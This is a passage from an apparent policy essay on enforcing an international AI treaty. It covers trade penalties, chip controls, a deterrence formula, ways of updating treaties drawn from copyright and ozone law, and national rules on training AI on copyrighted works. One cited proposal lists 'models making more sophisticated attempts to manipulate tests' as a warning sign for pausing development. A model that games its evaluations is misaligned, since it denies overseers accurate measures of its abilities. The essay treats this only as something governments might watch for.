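Washington has also used trade to discourage digital rules. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American chips. In December the US Trade Representative warned the EU that European service companies, including Mistral AI, could face fees or restrictions because of its treatment of American companies.

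The Malaysian agreement includes a related promise not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. These taxes are not safety rules, and some digital laws do burden foreign companies more than local ones. But the August threat was to restrict access to chips, the penalty that Trager and colleagues want to reserve for countries that regulate too little. A government that expects to lose access to chips for regulating AI will not adopt strict rules to keep that access.

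Members of an AI agreement could promise never to retaliate against one another for applying the common standards. The WTO did not permanently restrain American use of Section 301, so this promise would also be worth little without the American government's support.

### How large a penalty would have to be

The inequality from the section on trade linkage gives a rough answer. A government does at least as well by complying when *g* ≤ *p*·*δ*ᴸ·*c*. Here *g* is the yearly gain from a breach, *c* is the yearly penalty, *p* is the chance that the other members prove the breach, *L* is the delay in years, and *δ* is the weight the government gives to next year compared with this one.

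In the copyright example, with *p* at 0.9, *L* at 3 and *δ* at 0.9, the penalty had to be about 1.5 times the gain. An AI breach is harder to detect. If *p* is 0.4 and the other figures stay the same, the right side is 0.4 × 0.729 × *c*, or about 0.29*c*. The yearly penalty must then be about 3.4 times the yearly gain.

If a country saved $5 billion a year by skipping tests, deterring it would take a penalty of roughly $17 billion a year, which is less than 4 per cent of the value of the goods Americans bought from China in 2024. Cutting the delay from three years to six months would reduce the required penalty a little, to about 2.6 times the gain. Better detection would help more, since doubling *p* halves the required penalty.

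Rewards for compliance add to the deterrent, because a violator would lose them. If they are worth *b* a year, on top of the penalty *c*, the condition becomes *g* ≤ *p*·*δ*ᴸ·(*c* + *b*). If a trade threat against regulation means that a country can expect to lose *t* a year for adopting the rules, the left side becomes *g* + *t*. If *t* equals *g*, then *c* + *b* must be 6.9 times *g*, twice as much as before.

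### When a breach brings a lasting lead

This assumes that the penalty still hurts when it arrives. A country that pirates films gains some money each year and remains as dependent on its export markets as before, but one that secretly trains a much more capable model might use it to design better chips, speed up its own research or strengthen its armed forces. After a few years it might no longer need the markets that had closed to it, or the other members might need its products too much to keep their markets closed.

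Call the year in which that happens *T*. The penalty then counts only from year *L* to year *T*, and the condition for compliance becomes

*g* ≤ *p*·(*δ*ᴸ − *δ*ᵀ)·*c*.

With *L* at 3 and *T* at 5, the bracket is 0.729 − 0.590, or about 0.139, and the penalty must be 18 times the yearly gain. If *T* is 3 or less, the violator escapes before the penalty starts, and no penalty is large enough. Even these figures understate the penalty needed, because they hold the gain constant and put no value on the lead itself.

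Controls on chips could help by postponing *T*. If a country without a supply of new chips needed ten years instead of five to reach a decisive lead, the required penalty would fall from 18 to about 6.6 times the gain. The violation would still be possible, but other governments would have time to find it and respond. This kind of prevention makes penalties more useful, and a treaty could use both.

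Pausing before a danger appears has the same purpose. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and that specified kinds of development slow or stop when those signs appear. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that compliance is the rational choice. The inequality expresses the same reasoning, which holds only while *T* is comfortably later than *L*.

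Chip controls have to begin early, because withholding new chips does not affect those a country already owns. A government planning to break the rules could stockpile chips first. Members could respond by delivering chips in instalments or, as MIRI proposes, by supervising existing large clusters.

### AI inside products and on the internet

The import ban would be hard to apply at a border. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified country's model wrote the software in a washing machine. Trager and colleagues mention technical ways to mark digital files, and timber certification, in which each company that handles the wood records where it came from. They also accept that controlling software is harder than controlling goods.

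The Montreal Protocol's members faced almost the same question, because the treaty called on them to consider banning products made with the prohibited chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because the finished products held no reliable trace of the chemicals. They kept the rest of the trade ban. An AI agreement could likewise cover only models, AI services and chips, and leave out goods made with AI but not containing it, such as a washing machine. The penalty would be smaller, but officials could enforce it.

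Governments could also put the burden of proof on importers. Since 2022, American law has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. Such a rule would be much harder to run for AI, because engineers in any country can use a foreign model without leaving a shipping record. American chip controls are easier to extend. Under the November rule, a covered chip remains controlled after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign product, however small its share of the product's value.

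Models that anyone can download raise a different problem, because no shipment crosses a border and copies remain after a country loses its certificate. A developer that gives a model away also has no sales of that model to lose, so *c* may be close to zero, although a company like Alibaba could still lose sales of cloud services and other exports. Members could forbid their own cloud companies to host uncertified models and their large businesses to use them, but individuals and small companies would probably keep using them.

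The United States has moved away from controlling model exports. The January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful models, except those whose weights were already published. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed this control as well.

### Chinese chips and retaliation

Denying a country chips works only if it can't make enough of its own. Huawei's Ascend chips already give Chinese developers an alternative. In May 2025 the United States warned companies that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Such a warning is hard to enforce inside China.

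As domestic chips replace imported ones, the penalty shrinks. If a country could replace 60 per cent of what it lost, only 40 per cent of *c* would remain, and a penalty that had to be 3.4 times the gain would need a nominal value of about 8.6 times the gain. Denying chips to China also gives Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei. Supporters of selling to China argue that exports keep its developers dependent on American technology. Opponents answer that the same chips train the models that worry them. Both have a point, because a government can withhold only what another country still buys, but every chip sold to preserve that leverage also brings *T* closer. The 50 per cent cap in the January 2026 rule was a compromise between the two positions, and the published conditions include no estimate of either effect.

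Companies have their own ways round trade barriers. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay in China Focus, observes that after a decade of tariffs and export controls most American firms rerouted their business instead of leaving China. It argues that the prospects are better for AI, because few companies train advanced models and they have not yet built a network of subsidiaries and export routes for that work. The chip trade through South-East Asia suggests that such workarounds are already developing for hardware.

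China can also retaliate. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its restricted list. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. International Trade Insights (2025) reported that Washington announced a deal with China on 1 November and suspended the ownership rule from 10 November. BIS (2025) set the suspension to last a year.

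This is a serious problem for a scheme that requires every member to enforce the ban. If China lost its certificate, Germany and Japan would have to give up Chinese AI products and go without whatever China withheld in return. Some members might leave the scheme instead and start the cascade that Trager and colleagues describe. If the United States lost its certificate, members would have to give up the products of most leading laboratories. The scheme would put the most pressure on countries such as Malaysia, which need foreign chips and have no frontier developer, and the least on China and the United States, whose models matter most.

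According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes Washington has leverage and has said that Beijing wants to discuss guardrails because the United States leads in AI. A lead may persuade a rival to negotiate, but it also gives that rival a reason to suspect that any common limit would make the lead permanent.

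The two governments might more easily agree on restraint that neither has to enforce. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither made its policy depend on the other's, because each wanted the restraint for its own reasons. In the inequality, *g* was already zero or below. But a declaration alone would not reduce the temptation to skip safety tests that delay a profitable model.

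## Keeping treaty rules up to date

Penalties can enforce only the rules in a treaty, and new technology can make those rules obsolete. Members of the Berne Convention last revised its rules on authors' rights in July 1971, four months before Intel began selling its first microprocessor. Under Article 27(3), such a revision passes only if no member votes against it. Amendments to the administrative articles need only three quarters of the votes, or four fifths in a few cases, and members last amended those articles in 1979.

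Unanimity has become harder to reach as membership has grown. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of voting against a proposal, it would pass about 90 per cent of the time with ten members, 55 per cent with 60 (roughly the number in 1971) and 16 per cent with today's 181. In practice, governments vote in blocs, and the main ones have opposing aims. Exporters of books and films fear that a new conference would weaken authors' rights, as the Stockholm protocol of 1967 would have done, while many importers fear that it would strengthen them.

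### Side agreements and interpretive statements

In 1991 a WIPO committee began work on a protocol to the Berne Convention, and in December 1996 governments adopted the result as the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Because it was a side agreement under Article 20 of Berne, it did not need the consent of countries that stayed out. It gives authors control over whether their works are put online and requires members to provide legal remedies against people who break copy protection. It took effect in March 2002, after thirty countries had joined, and now has more than 110 members. Dozens of Berne members have not joined and do not have to provide these protections unless another agreement requires them to.

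Negotiators in 1996 could not agree whether a temporary copy, such as the one a computer holds in memory while it displays a web page, needs the author's permission. They dropped the proposed article and adopted a statement that the Berne Convention's existing right over copying applies fully to digital works. Delegates passed the statement's second sentence, which counts digital storage as copying, by a vote rather than by consensus, so lawyers disagree about its weight. Another statement lets countries extend their existing exceptions to digital networks and create new exceptions.

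Such statements can be adopted quickly because no parliament has to ratify them, but they can only clarify a treaty's existing text. The Doha Declaration, for example, confirmed countries' freedom to license patented medicines, but loosening the limits on exports required a waiver and then an amendment.

### How a bilateral concession spreads

Most new duties since 1996 have come from trade agreements between two or a few countries. TRIPS lets a country decide whether its courts can award pre-set damages, which a copyright owner can receive without proving a loss. The 2003 trade agreement between the United States and Singapore required both countries to make these damages available, a typical TRIPS-plus clause. Singapore changed its law the next year to allow up to S$10,000 for each work.

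The most-favoured-nation rule in Article 4 of TRIPS then required Singapore to offer the same remedy to nationals of every other WTO member. A French publisher could use it in a Singapore court even though France had given Singapore nothing in return. The WTO's agreement on goods lets countries limit the tariff cuts in a free trade agreement to its members, but TRIPS has no matching exception.

The rule did not change the law in Malaysia or Morocco. The standard spread to other countries one agreement at a time because American negotiators reused much the same text with each new partner. In each of these countries, Article 4 extended the benefit to nationals of all WTO members.

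Lowering the standard again is difficult. Singapore would break its agreement with the United States if it abolished pre-set damages, and rights owners from many other countries would object to losing them. A bilateral agreement cannot authorize less protection than TRIPS or Berne requires. A country that promises copyright terms of at least 50, 60 and 70 years in three agreements must provide 70 years to comply with all three. The legal scholar Peter Drahos has called this a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. TRIPS also has a simplified procedure, in Article 71.2, for amendments that raise protection to a level every member has already accepted elsewhere, but it has no equivalent for lowering protection.

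The trend toward stricter intellectual property rules sometimes reverses. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, the eleven remaining countries suspended about twenty provisions, roughly half of them on intellectual property, including a copyright term of the author's life plus 70 years. They had accepted the suspended provisions largely for access to the American market. Japan still moved to the longer copyright term in December 2018, as its trade agreement with the EU required.

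### A rejected treaty and a treaty for readers

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement would have tightened intellectual property enforcement rules for many countries at once. The EU and ten other governments, including Japan and the United States, negotiated it outside both WIPO and the WTO between 2008 and 2010. It covered damages, customs seizures, criminal penalties and the breaking of digital locks. The negotiators kept most drafts secret, and leaked versions raised fears that internet users could lose their connections, although the final text did not require that. Large protests began in Poland in January 2012. On 4 July the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

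The vote prevented standards from rising but did not lower any existing ones. The agreement was also unusually easy to reject because it covered only enforcement. By contrast, a parliament that rejects a trade agreement over its copyright chapter also gives up the tariff cuts.

The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 made some copyright exceptions compulsory. Blind readers' organizations had estimated that publishers issued fewer than a tenth of books in formats such as Braille or audio. Many countries had no exception that let charities make their own versions, and charities that could lawfully make them often could not send them abroad, so libraries in Spain and Argentina might each have to record the same novel. Members of the treaty, which entered into force in 2016 (WIPO, 2026), must allow accessible copies to be made and exchanged across borders.

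Publishers lost little because they rarely sold accessible editions, and a country may limit its exception to books that readers cannot buy in an accessible format on reasonable terms. The beneficiaries were also easy to define. An exception for teaching would affect the main market for textbooks, which helps explain why governments have struggled to repeat the success.

### Whether harmonization only means stronger rights

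Critics say that governments harmonize authors' rights but leave readers' rights optional. In 2012 WIPO's members told their copyright committee to work towards an international instrument on exceptions for education, research and people with other disabilities. They still disagree on whether it should be binding. At WIPO's July 2026 assemblies, African countries called a binding treaty essential, while the United States and the EU opposed one, according to Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026). The network, which campaigns for developing countries, adds that today's rich countries built up their education and culture through extensive copying. Khan's work on American publishing supports that claim for the United States.

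Opponents of a new treaty reply that countries already have enough freedom to write exceptions. *2026 Interventions to Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights* (2026), from STM, an association of academic publishers, credits the three-step test with a long record of balancing the interests of authors and users. Collecting societies argue that licences give schools access without new exceptions.

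The reply is fairly strong for domestic uses, since Kenya does not need a treaty to let its teachers copy a chapter. It is weaker for exchange across borders, where the Marrakesh Treaty solved a problem that no country could solve alone. A compulsory exception would also be harder to give up in a trade agreement or when a trading partner's publishers complain, as American publishers did about South Africa's bill.

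The criticism leaves out that WIPO also often fails to strengthen rights. Its members have discussed a treaty for broadcasters for more than 27 years without concluding one, and the United States is among those objecting to the current draft. Stalemate at WIPO affects both sides, but countries that want stronger rights can sign bilateral agreements instead.

Reports differ on how far the exceptions talks have progressed. *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es* (2026) says the committee has already decided to begin work on a text, whereas Third World Network describes countries as still asking for that work to start. Both say the chair will draft an informal document. The EU is open to a non-binding result.

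### Four answers on AI training

Developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and pictures to train AI models. Berne gives authors control over copying but leaves exceptions largely to national law, and four large markets have reached different answers:

| | May a company train on works without a licence? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts decide case by case under fair use | One appeal ruling, and many cases pending |
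| EU | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | Parliament has proposed a register and payment |
| Japan | Generally yes, with no opt-out | The exception in Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act remains broad |
| United Kingdom | No general exception for commercial training | The government has postponed reform |

American law on AI training became slightly clearer on 29 September 2026. The company ROSS had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from the database Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that copyright protected the summaries and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first ruling by an American appeals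 court on whether AI training can be fair use.

The ruling may not decide the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out that the ROSS tool did not generate text and that the summaries involved relatively little creativity. In June 2025 two California judges had found that training Anthropic's and Meta's models was fair use on the facts before them, but they disagreed about how to treat competition from a model's output. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the appeal court protected wording when there were few other ways to say the same thing.

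The EU's opt-out dates from a 2019 directive. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a resolution calling for a register, compulsory payment, and the application of EU copyright law to every generative model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* (2026) stresses that the resolution is not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has its first AI copyright case, according to Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026).

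Britain's government tried to find a compromise by proposing a copyright exception with an opt-out, but it failed to win support. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation opposed the proposal, many of them from people in the creative industries who expected to lose income. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked it, because other countries were more permissive. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, the government dropped its preference for the exception and promised not to change the law until ministers were confident the reform would work. It also expects developers to favour countries with flexible laws. Where training takes place also affects legal claims. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

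### Testing Japan's exception

Japan's exception is the hardest case for the three-step test. Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work to analyse information, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. The permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

Japan could argue that the exception is a "special case" because it covers a defined purpose, such as using a novel to calculate statistics about language without anyone reading it. But the exception covers every kind of work and every company, and the WTO panel on music in bars objected to an exemption that reached 70 per cent of American eating places. Wolters Kluwer thinks a broad reading of Article 30-4 is hard to reconcile with this condition.

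The exception must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. The same WTO panel counted future uses as normal exploitation if they were likely to acquire considerable economic importance. Publishers already sell training licences, so free training could deprive them of that market. Japan could answer that this reasoning is circular, since developers mostly pay for licences where they think the law might require them. Separately, a model's output may compete with existing works. A model that reproduces a novel plainly competes with it, but it is less clear that generating many new novels conflicts with the normal exploitation of any particular old one.

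Japan's proviso closely follows the last condition, on unreasonable prejudice. Officials there give the example of a database that its owner sells for analysis, which a developer could not copy without permission. An exception must meet all three conditions, so the proviso is not enough if the exception fails either of the other two. The exception would probably pass if Japanese courts apply the proviso strictly, but it would be at serious risk of failing the second condition if they let developers ignore an established licensing market. No WTO member has asked a panel to rule on the exception.

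The European proposals have legal problems. If the EU applied its law to AI training abroad, a complaint would fit better under the WTO's rules on services than under TRIPS. Wolters Kluwer suggests that applying EU law this way may raise a national treatment issue under TRIPS, but that looks doubtful because that duty protects foreign copyright owners, not foreign developers. A register could also conflict with Berne's ban on formalities if foreign authors had to sign up to keep control of their works.

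### No treaty on AI and copyright

WIPO's assistant director general, Ken-Ichiro Natsume, said at a summit in Geneva in July 2026 that the organization's members had not agreed to negotiate a treaty on AI and intellectual property (*Reflections on the AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, 2026). Speakers there said that private licences were spreading faster than legislation and that court decisions might gradually bring countries closer together.

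WIPO is working on less binding projects. In December 2025 its copyright committee ordered a study of national approaches to AI training, on the understanding that the study committed nobody to a work plan (WIPO's *Summary by the Chair*, 2025). The plans WIPO (2026) presented in July consist of a discussion forum, technical exchanges on topics such as watermarks, software for intellectual property offices, and training. At the forum in November, WIPO's head, Daren Tang, asked how the intellectual property system could adapt faster, according to TMTPost's *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*.

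Slow treaty updates are probably tolerable in copyright. If governments take ten years to agree on rules for training AI on copyrighted works, courts can still award authors money for past copying, and national laws will govern training in different ways in the meantime.

### Safety rules that must change within months

A treaty on frontier AI would not have that long. Suppose again that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. The WIPO Copyright Treaty took just over five years from adoption to entry into force. Over the same period, the computing needed for a capability would fall from 10^25 operations to about 3 × 10^22. If an AI treaty set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations when it was adopted, the threshold would be about 300 times too high to cover that capability when the treaty took effect.

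Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined this danger in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, before governments had any rules for frontier models. They note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the Uruguay Round, with 125 parties, took 91 months. The Uruguay Round also covered services, farming and copyright, so the number of members explains only part of the delay. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warn that a central institution may fail to respond to problems outside its original mission, and that an ineffective one may even block better efforts.

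They do not conclude that AI governance should stay fragmented. They recommend designs that allow for change, such as periodic renegotiation, separate modules and expiry dates, and treaties in other fields have tried several such methods:

| Method | Example | Who must agree to a change | A country that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Berne | Every member that votes | Can block it |
| Framework convention with protocols | Ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987 | The countries that join each protocol | Can stay out |
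| Majority adjustment | Faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds, with majorities of both developing and other members | Is bound |
| Tacit acceptance | Ship safety rules | Two-thirds, and then the change applies unless enough members object | Is exempt if it objects |
| Expiry date | The TRIPS moratorium on non-violation complaints | All members, to renew it | Can end it |

Huang proposes a framework convention for AI, but such conventions have led to binding protocols at very different speeds. The 1985 ozone convention contained no binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The climate convention was adopted in 1992, but a protocol with binding targets did not come into force until 2005. The method works quickly only if governments already want a binding protocol, and without one an AI framework would be little more than another declaration.

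The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is a better model for technical limits. In 1987 its members agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. No parliament had to ratify these adjustments, which bind every member six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical requires ratification, so governments kept control over the treaty's scope.

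The 1974 ship safety convention introduced tacit acceptance because amendments to the previous version were still waiting for enough governments to accept them. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless more than a third of members object or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. An AI treaty could use computing power instead of tonnage, but the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI computing power, so it could block any amendment alone.

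Even these procedures are slow by AI standards. A ship safety amendment normally takes at least eighteen months from adoption to effect. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Members added such agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. An AI treaty would need shorter periods and a committee that could act between annual meetings. The EU has a similar procedure in its own law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six.

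An expiry date forces governments to review a rule, but it favours whoever gains from having no rule. Any country could end the TRIPS moratorium by refusing to consent to its renewal. Negotiators could choose a safer default, such as a compute threshold that falls by two-thirds every year unless a majority votes to keep it unchanged. This idea is an extrapolation from these treaties, not an existing proposal.

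Countries may also take a dispute over new rules to another forum. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping and cite the move of intellectual property to the WTO. They note that the United States has led most successful attempts. Campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines also helped create a separate forum, which produced a ban in 1997, though without the United States, Russia or China. On AI, the United States and China could keep difficult questions in their bilateral channel, where no other country can vote.

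### Rules that can only tighten

TRIPS-plus clauses became hard to reverse because the companies that benefited from them defended them. Safety rules have weaker defenders and may need more protection against being loosened. The EU's Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, and it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before most of them had begun to apply. A treaty that allowed its rules to be tightened but not loosened would have prevented such a delay.

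A one-way rule would also preserve mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new test is equally likely to be useful, with a benefit of 10 a year, or useless and obstructive, with a harm of 15 a year. Over ten years, a permanent rule requiring the test has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150, or −25, so a sensible government would refuse it. If members can drop a useless test after a year, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 15, or 42.5. Governments will probably agree to less if they cannot undo a rule.

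"Tighter" is also harder to define for AI. A copyright term of 70 years is longer than one of 50, but a newer test of whether a model can help with pathogens might catch more dangerous models while missing a few that the old test caught. Tightening one limit can also create another danger. Cihon and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with HFCs, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016. Kaplan similarly objects that developers might respond to a limit on perplexity by using more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's proposed limits are meant to loosen as safety methods improve, which a rule that allows only tightening would forbid.

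A treaty could make its limits harder, but not impossible, to loosen. Members might tighten a limit by a simple majority but need three-quarters to relax it, and an emergency restriction could lapse after six months unless they confirmed it. The three-quarters majority would be needed only to raise the level of risk that a model must stay below. Members could change the tests in either direction by a simple majority, because evaluators will keep finding that old tests no longer measure what they were supposed to.
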